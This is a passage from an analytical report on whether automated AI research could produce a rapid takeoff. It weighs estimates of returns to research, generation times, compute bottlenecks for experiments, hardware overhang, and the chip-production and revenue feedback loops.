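The most detailed attempt to correct for these biases is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, which puts *r* at 1.4, and adjust it five times:

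- up to 2.8, because more efficient training produces more capable systems, and they value each doubling of training efficiency at about two doublings of the number of copies;
- up to 4, for improvements in post-training;
- down to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing;
- down to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware;
- down to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI can automate research.

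The adjustments almost triple the original estimate and then cut the result by more than two thirds. Most of the adjustments are guesses, so the final estimate is close to the original partly by luck. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60 per cent chance that progress initially accelerates.

Davidson and Houlden's forecast begins when a laboratory can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Although this multiplies research labour by 900, they expect software progress to become only about eight times faster at first, with a range from 2 to 32. They cite a survey in which five AI researchers considered the same scenario and, on average, expected AI progress as a whole to become five times faster. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and hold compute fixed, software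 progress would have to become ten times faster to produce that overall speed-up. A simple economic model gave a figure of 15 for software. They chose eight partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

Their simulation also limits how far software can improve. They guess that it could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before reaching that limit. Part of this range comes from comparing an AI researcher that takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train with a human lifetime of learning, which they put at 10²⁴ FLOP. The rest depends on how much better than a brain a learning system could be, which they admit is massively uncertain.

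The simulation gives about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that they will compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the total progress in a typical recent year, including the contribution of growing compute. Software accounts for about half of that total, so making three years of progress in one year through software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

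These headline numbers owe less to feedback than they seem to. Davidson and Houlden give an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 the same probability as one between 4 and 8, 8 and 16, or 16 and 32. The chance that it is at least six is therefore 60 per cent. If the pace never changed after the initial jump, the forecast for one year would be almost the same:

| Progress and time | Forethought's simulation | Initial jump alone |
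|---|---|---|
| 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

Feedback speeds up progress in some runs of the simulation and slows it in others, and over a year the two effects roughly cancel out. Feedback matters much more for the extreme outcomes, which the initial jump cannot produce. In the middle case, where *r* starts at 1.2, each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before. Returns then worsen as software approaches its limits, and by the time *r* has fallen below 1, feedback has increased the pace by at most about a third. For more moderate takeoffs, the size of the initial jump matters at least as much as *r*, which has been the subject of most of the debate.

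Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual build-up, in which AI increasingly speeds up research before it can automate all of it. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent. They think it rose because they used more favourable values for *r* and the distance to the limits. They used those values because this simulation starts earlier, when more easy improvements remain.

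Forethought's 60 per cent forecast assumes full automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 pilot study in which METR asked forecasters, without that assumption, how likely effective compute was to grow three times as fast as before by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Doubts about when full automation will arrive could explain the whole gap between these answers and Forethought's.

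### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself with today's mix of people and AI, which avoids the question of full automation. In September 2026 they published a rough calculation based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

They first estimate the return to research. Efficiency, the number of researchers and the supply of chips for experiments were each roughly tripling every year, so a 1 per cent increase in research effort seems to produce a 1 per cent gain in efficiency over the long run. They then use Epoch's data to estimate that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises a model's ECI by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by at least 1 per cent. A full point, the difference between Claude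 Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to raise it by at least about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far AI falls short of this threshold by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. The newer model scores 16 points higher. When Sonnet was released, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), well below the threshold of 15 per cent. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration.

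Every number in this calculation is uncertain, and the errors point in different directions. The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average:

- People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point.
- Helping people work faster raises research effort by less than the reported gain, because research also needs compute.

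But the return per point can have risen recently without this showing in an average over 16 points. Suppose the first 11 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last five brought the total to four times. Each of the last five would then have raised productivity by about 22 per cent, and the loop would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return has been rising, and Chan and colleagues expect newer systems to be close to the threshold.

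The threshold could also be too high or too low. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho now estimates for all of training, while research effort only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7 per cent, which even the average of 9 per cent exceeds. The threshold would rise if new algorithms work well only at larger scales, because efficiency gains on fixed hardware would then add fewer ECI points than growing compute has. It would also rise if research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, because the return on each unit of effort would then be lower. Effort may be growing that fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

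Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the effect of better models, using a laboratory's spending. Older data imply that a gain of one ECI point has roughly the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model. If laboratories divide their budgets sensibly, the effect of extra copies on total research effort should match the share of the budget spent on running them. If a point is equivalent to 30 per cent more copies, a laboratory would have to spend more than half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 per cent threshold. If it is equivalent to only 15 per cent more, even spending the whole budget would not quite be enough. Nobody outside the companies knows the current share. The 15 to 30 per cent estimate is also weak, because it combines two studies of different tasks and models.

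More direct evidence about AI's contribution to research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Models also tend to beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimize a piece of code, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

METR ran an experiment to test whether spending more money on AI agents keeps producing results. The agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task volunteers have been working on in a public competition. Human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of improvement. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham (the lead author of the calculation) and a colleague compare an agent to an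 apple picker who quickly takes all the fruit within reach and gains nothing from more time under the same tree. The result is a reason not to treat a million copies of a model as a million researchers, although the published curve for agents comes from a single run and better models may make further progress.

METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that AI progress has sped up, while Naam's reading of OpenAI's records is less favourable to that conclusion.

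Neither observation settles the matter, as the mathematical scientist Burtsev (2026) explains in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He describes the loop with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for diseases, which compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder later research becomes. When the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow with each round. A company can make rapid progress with a number below 1 if it keeps adding chips and people. It can also pass 1 without anyone noticing, because the effects grow very slowly at first.

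Burtsev also argues that looking at one company may miss a feedback loop that runs between companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own work, and improvements from the other add 0.3. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is enough to sustain one. Improvements spread between companies through published papers, shared software and staff who change employers.

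### The time needed for one turn of the loop

Jones's equation treats feedback as immediate, so every small gain in efficiency enlarges the workforce at once. In practice, a laboratory first has to turn its discoveries into a working model. Ord calls the time for one full cycle of this feedback the "generation time" and argues that it sets the limit on how explosive growth can be.

His argument is easiest to follow with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In 1985 he imagined that AI systems had taken over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point there would have been infinitely many doublings.

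If no turn can take less than three months, the first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. After those 45 months, growth stops accelerating and speed rises 16-fold every year. Ord proves more generally that, however much each turn improves the system, growth cannot reach infinity by a fixed date unless the length of the turns shrinks towards zero fast enough.

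For AI, the slow part of each cycle of improvement is often a training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. A laboratory could shorten its runs, but on the same chips, a one-week run uses a thirteenth of the compute of a three-month run, so algorithms would have to become 13 times as efficient to produce an equally good model. Efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to make the model more capable.

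Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of retraining in a version of their simulation. Whenever the pace of progress doubled, the laboratory had to halve the length of its training runs. In a typical case where progress accelerates, software has to double about five times before the pace doubles, and shorter training runs raise this to six. The results barely changed. The chance of compressing three years of progress into one was 57 per cent with retraining and 56 per cent without it.

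However, this test leaves out the constraint that Ord considers most likely, because it assumes training runs can keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates. If the pace rose another eightfold, a three-month run would have to finish in 11 days. Engineers might manage that, but each further reduction would be harder.

A laboratory can also improve its systems without training a new model from scratch, by repeatedly post-training the same model or rewriting its "scaffold", the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. Ord notes that some of these improvement loops take only seconds. He doubts that they could continue for long by themselves, since an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will run out of improvements if the underlying model stays the same. Loops that depend on better pre-training take months, and one that required a successor to today's most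 advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

Burtsev similarly concludes from his own equations that the delay between generations becomes the main constraint as research gets faster. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six months between generations, even unlimited research speed could multiply the effect of an improvement by only about 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 a year.

A minimum generation time does not rule out a rapid takeoff. If each generation improves the system by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as AI shortens the generations. Once generations reach their minimum length, progress continues at a constant but much higher rate, then levels off as it approaches some ceiling. The fast, steady phase could be dangerous enough on its own, since a tenfold speed-up would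 deliver ten years of progress every year.

Ord's work also implies limits on what measurements could show. Suppose a capability measure grew 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. These figures would fit the usual equation, in which growth heads for infinity, but they would also fit a curve that accelerates forever and stays finite, or one that is about to level off. A return above the threshold today is evidence for an explosion, but it does not show how long the return will stay there. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, which would at least show how much room for further acceleration remains.

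### Acceleration that reaches only some skills

The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" capabilities, as opposed to the "broad" capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI research might therefore accelerate sharply while AI systems improve at their old pace in law, management or medicine.

There is good reason to expect at least some gap. Chan and colleagues note that an AI agent working on algorithms can make a change, test it and quickly see whether it helped, whereas feedback in biology may be slow, noisy or expensive. Ordinary training data will not fill the gap, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that already outperform them.

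In the equations, broad capabilities accelerate only if they keep responding to better algorithms as efficiency rises. Ord says that even in the extreme case of unlimited effective compute, today's methods might not succeed in areas where nobody can score the answers automatically.

A narrow acceleration would fit the definition of a rapid takeoff for software and mathematics, but it would not by itself be transformative AI. It might also spread to other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from a few examples during use. That would improve performance in almost every kind of work.

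The same unevenness exists inside AI research, and it can end an acceleration early. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the compute used by that process reduces the total from 100 to 75, which is a 33 per cent gain in efficiency. The next halving brings a gain of 20 per cent, and the one after that 11 per cent. The total can never fall below 50, so efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". For a while it may look the same as the start of an explosion, because during that time the loop is above the threshold.

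Some processes also have little room to improve. If a program runs a chip at half its theoretical speed, research can at most double the program's speed on that chip.

How long a spurt lasts depends on which parts of the work AI can improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. If the past is a guide, this counts against the laboratory scenarios, because the switch to a new architecture, the Transformer, accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

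A spurt can continue if AI takes over the slow parts of research before the easy gains run out. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Davidson and three economists, which finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. But there are no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they would slow the rest. Research judgment is an obvious candidate for the hardest, since models did poorly when METR tested it.

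## Whether experiments need more compute than a laboratory has

Even an automated researcher with excellent judgment has to test its ideas on chips. Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a model's design or training data will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two. If a laboratory replaces a thousand human researchers with a million artificial ones and adds no chips, each artificial researcher has at most a thousandth of the compute for tests that each human had.

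If progress depends on large experiments, most of the extra researchers will have little to do, and the laboratory scenarios will lead to a limited speedup instead of a takeoff. The low-compute scenarios would also be less plausible if only a huge training run could show that a new algorithm works. The hardware loop is affected least, because every new chip can run experiments.

### Where the compute goes now

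Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for customers. The final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million, or 10 per cent of the research and development total. The rest went on experiments, machine-written training data and models that were never released. These figures are based on investor documents seen by journalists, which included projections for the last quarter of the year.

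*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public. Final runs took about 23 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably somewhat lower than their share of the spending.

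Morrison, Smith and Strubell, in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), report that development work took up 82 per cent of the 8.34 million chip-hours used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models, compared with about half in earlier work. Development's share was 69 per cent for pre-training and 98 per cent for the stage in which the developers tried out mixtures of training data.

Forecasters who expect a takeoff also expect experiments to need a lot of compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will use 35 per cent of its compute for experiments and only 5 to 10 per cent for running its AI researchers.

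Heavy spending on experiments shows that laboratories value them at today's prices, but not that extra researchers would be useless. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1 per cent more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute accounts for the rest, 10 per cent more compute would add nearly 7 per cent to research effort, while 10 per cent more researchers would add about 3 per cent.

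A commenter on Epoch AI's article about algorithms similarly guesses that a laboratory with the same human staff and a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. But these figures are for fairly small changes to today's mix of people and chips, and automation could change that mix a thousandfold.

### The ceiling on extra labour

Economists describe larger changes with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

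*F* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*F* is research effort, *K* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labour. If *K* and *L* are measured relative to today's levels, all three start at 1 and α is compute's share of today's research budget. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher.

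When ρ is below zero, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. Research effort then approaches α^(1/ρ)*K*, so with compute fixed at 1, even unlimited labour can multiply it by no more than α^(1/ρ). If α is 0.5 and ρ is −1, the limit is 0.5^(−1), or 2. If ρ is −0.2, it is 0.5^(−5), or 32.

| ρ | σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour (α = 0.5) | Ceiling (α = 0.5) | Ceiling (α = 2/3) |
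|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 32 | none | none |

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), sets α at 0.5 throughout and calls it less important than ρ, but the last column suggests otherwise. If compute's share is two thirds rather than half, as the estimate of researchers' pay implies, a ceiling of 32 falls to less than 8.

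The ceiling also affects the feedback loop. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when growth on fixed hardware would keep accelerating after full automation:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the earlier one, that the returns to research effort *r* exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when compute's share is half and 3 when it is two thirds.
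- If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. A constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Even at σ = 1, where there is no ceiling, the central estimates of *r* from the history of AI research, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, would be too low. Davidson considers the returns comfortably large enough in that case, but that requires a higher *r*, which could come from better training that produces more capable researchers, for example. Progress could still be fast for a while with σ below 1. With ρ at −0.2 and α at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research ten times faster until easy ideas ran short.

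### Two answers from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. They then asked how much compute per employee rose when compute became cheaper relative to pay.

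Compute became far cheaper over the decade, and the laboratories bought much more of it per employee. In the baseline model, this gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of σ = 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for doubts about the data. At that value of σ, compute and researchers would be good substitutes, and a fixed amount of hardware would not put an upper limit on research progress.

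The second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. For example, if the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, a test at 1 per cent of the largest run costs five times as much. In this model, laboratories kept paying for large experiments although their price rose faster than wages, which suggests that researchers could not replace the experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 after allowing for doubts about the data.

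The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding a million researchers would not speed up progress unless the laboratory could also run more large experiments. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the conflict between the two results, because moving both estimates toward 1 by twice the larger standard error would still leave the first above 1 and the second below it.

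Both estimates depend on a crude assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the ratio was wrong but constant, σ would not change. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially sensitive to such a change, because a constant ratio means the number of large experiments each laboratory could run never changed. Measurements from Olmo cast doubt on a constant ratio, since development went from using about as much compute as the final runs to using more than four times as much.

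The baseline model has somewhat better data. But if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest training runs should have changed the estimate little, yet it moved it from 2.58 to −0.10. This favours the second model, but only weakly, because both models may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose they do, and a laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency. The improvement makes a test and a full training run more effective by the same factor, so a test that was too small to predict the full run's results is still too small.

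Suppose researchers can keep learning from experiments at a fixed level of capability. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Doubling both inputs doubles *F* whatever the value of σ, so the ceiling rises with every improvement. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest there would be no software intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest runs grow, but they consider it unclear whether experiments do need this.

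### How small a useful test can be

A laboratory with enough experimental compute for nine runs as large as its biggest model could instead run 9,000 tests at a thousandth of that size. A million AI researchers would then have one test for every 111 of them. If tests at a millionth of that size were informative, each researcher could run nine.

Small tests predict some things well. Developers routinely use them to forecast how a larger model's prediction error will fall with more compute. But extrapolating from them can also mislead, as it did with the Kaplan scaling guidance, whose flaw mattered mainly in large runs.

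The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small tests would have been enough to find several later improvements to the Transformer, but would have badly understated the advantage of the Transformer itself. If small tests reveal only minor improvements, automated researchers could find those quickly and still miss an advance as important as the Transformer.

The size of experiment needed also differs between stages of training. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) describes the development of Moshi, a speech model. Runs that used less than one chip-year made up 60 per cent of Moshi's post-training compute, while runs of more than five chip-years made up 43 per cent of its pre-training compute. Automated researchers might therefore find post-training easier to speed up than pre-training on fixed hardware.

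### The argument from other industries

With so little direct evidence about AI, researchers at Epoch AI used evidence from manufacturing. Davidson quotes their argument that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, and that substitution this weak would end a software-only takeoff before efficiency had improved tenfold. In his reconstruction, ρ is about −0.4, which would cap progress at about six times today's speed. He was told that estimates from across the economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies caps from about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

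Davidson has several reasons to expect a weaker limit in AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, whereas a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. Most studies also look at what happens soon after the change, but substitution becomes easier over time as companies find production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. A factory may take decades to adapt in this way, but he thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks.

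Studies of manufacturing also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. A better researcher can choose more promising experiments, design each one to answer more than one question, and stop it as soon as it is clearly failing.

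Davidson answers the claim that only large experiments count by pointing out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's total stock of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a more moderate limit, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and may have made up for the loss. The world's total is also a poor measure of what the leading laboratories had, since their compute for experiments may have grown relative to their largest runs.

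Davidson's last main argument is that AI progress has several routes, and a takeoff needs only one that avoids the compute bottleneck. Researchers might learn to extrapolate from small tests, design much better experiments, improve the software around an existing model, or have models produce their own training data. This is plausible, though the gains from improving that software run out, and generating data also takes compute.

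He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, largely because he finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, or even thirtyfold. He acknowledges that a sceptic can accept a low ceiling on this speed-up. His claim that values in this range barely differ until labour has grown about 100,000-fold is too strong. In his own formula, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress ten times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0.

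Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Progress would have to be five times as fast as now if efficiency currently grows tenfold a year, and more than ten times as fast if it grows threefold. A sixfold ceiling on the speed-up would leave little or no room for that, but a 32-fold ceiling would allow it. Anson Ho later put the chance of a similar outcome at about 15 per cent, near the bottom of Davidson's range. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls the case for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence for it shaky.

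### Experiments on the experiments

Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that more modelling of existing data will not settle the dispute. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how many useful innovations each group finds. If groups with a hundredth of the compute found nearly as many, compute would look like a weak bottleneck. If the number of innovations fell almost in proportion to the budget, large numbers of AI researchers on fixed hardware would probably achieve little.

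Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The formula suggests that the survey would reveal little about ρ. With α at 0.5 and compute fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 33 per cent if ρ is −1, by 40 per cent if it is −0.2 and by 41 per cent if it is 0, and no manager could distinguish the last two. A hundredfold increase in labour would separate all three cases, because research effort would rise 2-fold, 6-fold and 10-fold respectively. A laboratory could run an experiment of that size with AI agents, though not by hiring people.

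Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. A laboratory could rank fifty ideas using small models, then test them again on increasingly large ones. If the best small-scale ideas stayed near the top, this would support Davidson's view. If the ranking kept changing, a million researchers with small budgets would mostly choose the wrong ideas. Gundlach and colleagues did something similar, but only with very small models.

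No laboratory appears to have published a randomized experiment of either kind. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed randomized labour and compute among the data they wanted, and in October Tadepalli presented a model but left the role of experimental compute to later research. METR's test of spending on AI agents comes closest, but it did not establish whether the agents stalled for lack of good ideas or of compute to try them. A full answer would require training runs near the largest size, which only a few companies can afford.

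## Whether AI can expand its own hardware quickly

If automated researchers need large experiments, a laboratory will eventually need more chips. The hardware loop can produce a rapid takeoff only if AI greatly speeds up chip supply. The low-compute and laboratory scenarios could still happen if supply grew slowly, but new chips might then arrive too late to make up for a laboratory's software loop that was slightly too weak to sustain itself.

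### When cheap hardware comes first

Many early forecasts of human-level AI started from hardware. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) attributes versions of one argument to Ray Solomonoff, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge. According to this argument, computers will keep getting exponentially cheaper, so processing power greater than the human brain's will be inexpensive within several decades. Someone will then probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades, which would put its arrival before 2060.

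Critics mostly attacked the step from hardware to software, because having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to program a mind. Sandberg took this objection seriously in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk he co-presented. He noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machines had not become more intelligent to anything like the same degree. He suggested that progress depends on rare insights that must come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

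Shulman and Sandberg then worked out what each view implies about the speed of takeoff:

1. More hardware lets an AI run faster, think harder or run in more copies, so the supply of chips limits how much a new AI can do.
2. If hardware is the last obstacle, someone will build the first human-level AI as soon as a leading project can afford a big enough computer. Little hardware will be left over for extra copies, so takeoff can at first go only as fast as hardware improves.
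3. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, they can run many copies at once, and takeoff can be sudden.

Some researchers have concluded that an AI takeoff would probably be gradual if it came early and sharp if it came late. The total computing power of chips has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if the necessary software arrived five years later, the chips available to run it would have about a hundred times as much computing power.

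Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth, but that is true only if the missing software arrives all at once. Language models have improved in many steps, and companies have used each improvement almost immediately. The Transformer's advantage also grew as companies bought more chips, so hardware helped produce the software gains. Someone who expects many more such steps can consistently expect a late and gradual takeoff. The 2010 argument applies best to the low-compute scenarios, in which one discovery makes most of the difference.

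### Whether there is an overhang now

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as existing chips that people can divert to powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. Without an overhang, the first powerful system would be very expensive and copies would stay rare for a while.

AI laboratories already use most of the chips they can get, but chips that are in use can still be diverted. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, customers worldwide had received AI chips with the computing power of roughly 15 million Nvidia H100s by late 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's share at 1.7 million, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

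If OpenAI had taken over every AI chip in the world, its compute would have grown about ninefold, less than the 17-fold growth it had achieved over the previous two years through ordinary expansion. A laboratory can also move chips from serving customers to research. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy, so the chips that trained it can run a great many copies as soon as training ends. Laboratories therefore have this overhang even when all their chips are busy.

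The overhang could be far larger in the low-compute scenarios. If Steven Byrnes is right that a single gaming card could run a human-level system, the chips of late 2025 could have run at least 15 million such systems. If one system needed 100,000 H100s, the same chips could have run only 150. Nobody can say how big the overhang is because the algorithm hasn't been found.

### The hardware and revenue loops

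AI could expand its hardware by designing better chips or by producing more of them. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats these as separate feedback loops, because design needs only thinking, while fully automated production also needs robots.

They estimate *r* for each loop, and *r* again has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. For chip production, *r* also covers the work of robots.

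| Loop | Estimate of *r* | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | |
| Chip technology | Perhaps 4, or less near physical limits | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

For chip technology, they start from an estimate that *r* has recently been about 5. They reduce it to 3 because researchers' work is only part of the input, double it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, and cut it to 4 because easy improvements run out. For production, they argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and that any improvement in robot technology pushes *r* above 1. They call the piece a rough research note, and the probabilities exclude regulation and other human obstacles.

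The starting value of 5 agrees with the chip industry's record from 1971 to 2014, which David Thorstad cited. The industry doubled its research effort about 4.2 times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about 5 times for each doubling of research effort. Ideas got much harder to find, but the returns were still high enough that a loop of automated chip designers would accelerate, at least until it reached physical limits.

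Revenue creates another loop, because better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that higher output can also pay for more data and may relieve bottlenecks elsewhere. If a dollar's worth of chips earns $1.50 over its lifetime and the company spends 60 per cent of that on new chips, it reinvests only 90 cents for each original dollar, so the loop fades. But if better designs have meanwhile cut the price of computing by a third, those 90 cents buy 1.35 times as much compute as the original dollar did, and the loop sustains itself.

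Investment in computing infrastructure is already large compared with the economy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that it reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. Another four doublings would take it past a fifth of GDP. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of five of the largest technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow within months, after which they would need to borrow or draw on savings. Its study of Anthropic nevertheless suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. AI revenue could therefore support hardware growth at the present pace for a few years, but further growth would require AI to make the whole economy larger.

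### How long each step takes

A new AI chip usually takes two years or more to design, although a company with several teams can release one every year. Manufacturing then takes several months, because each silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps. Building a new factory takes longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

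Epoch AI finds that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Connecting one to the grid, or building a large power plant for it, can take longer than building the data centre, so some developers install gas turbines on site.

AI can shorten some of these steps much more than others. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and another eight to manufacture and install. If AI cuts the design time to one month, the total falls from 32 months to nine. But if the chip needs a new factory that takes 42 months to build, and engineers can design the chip in the meantime, the total is 50 months whether the design takes 24 months or one.

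The quickest hardware gains would come from better chip designs that existing factories can make, or from switching factories that make phone and computer chips to AI chips. Robots could eventually speed up factory construction, but someone would first have to build the robots, mostly in factories that people run.

### How two weak loops can reinforce each other

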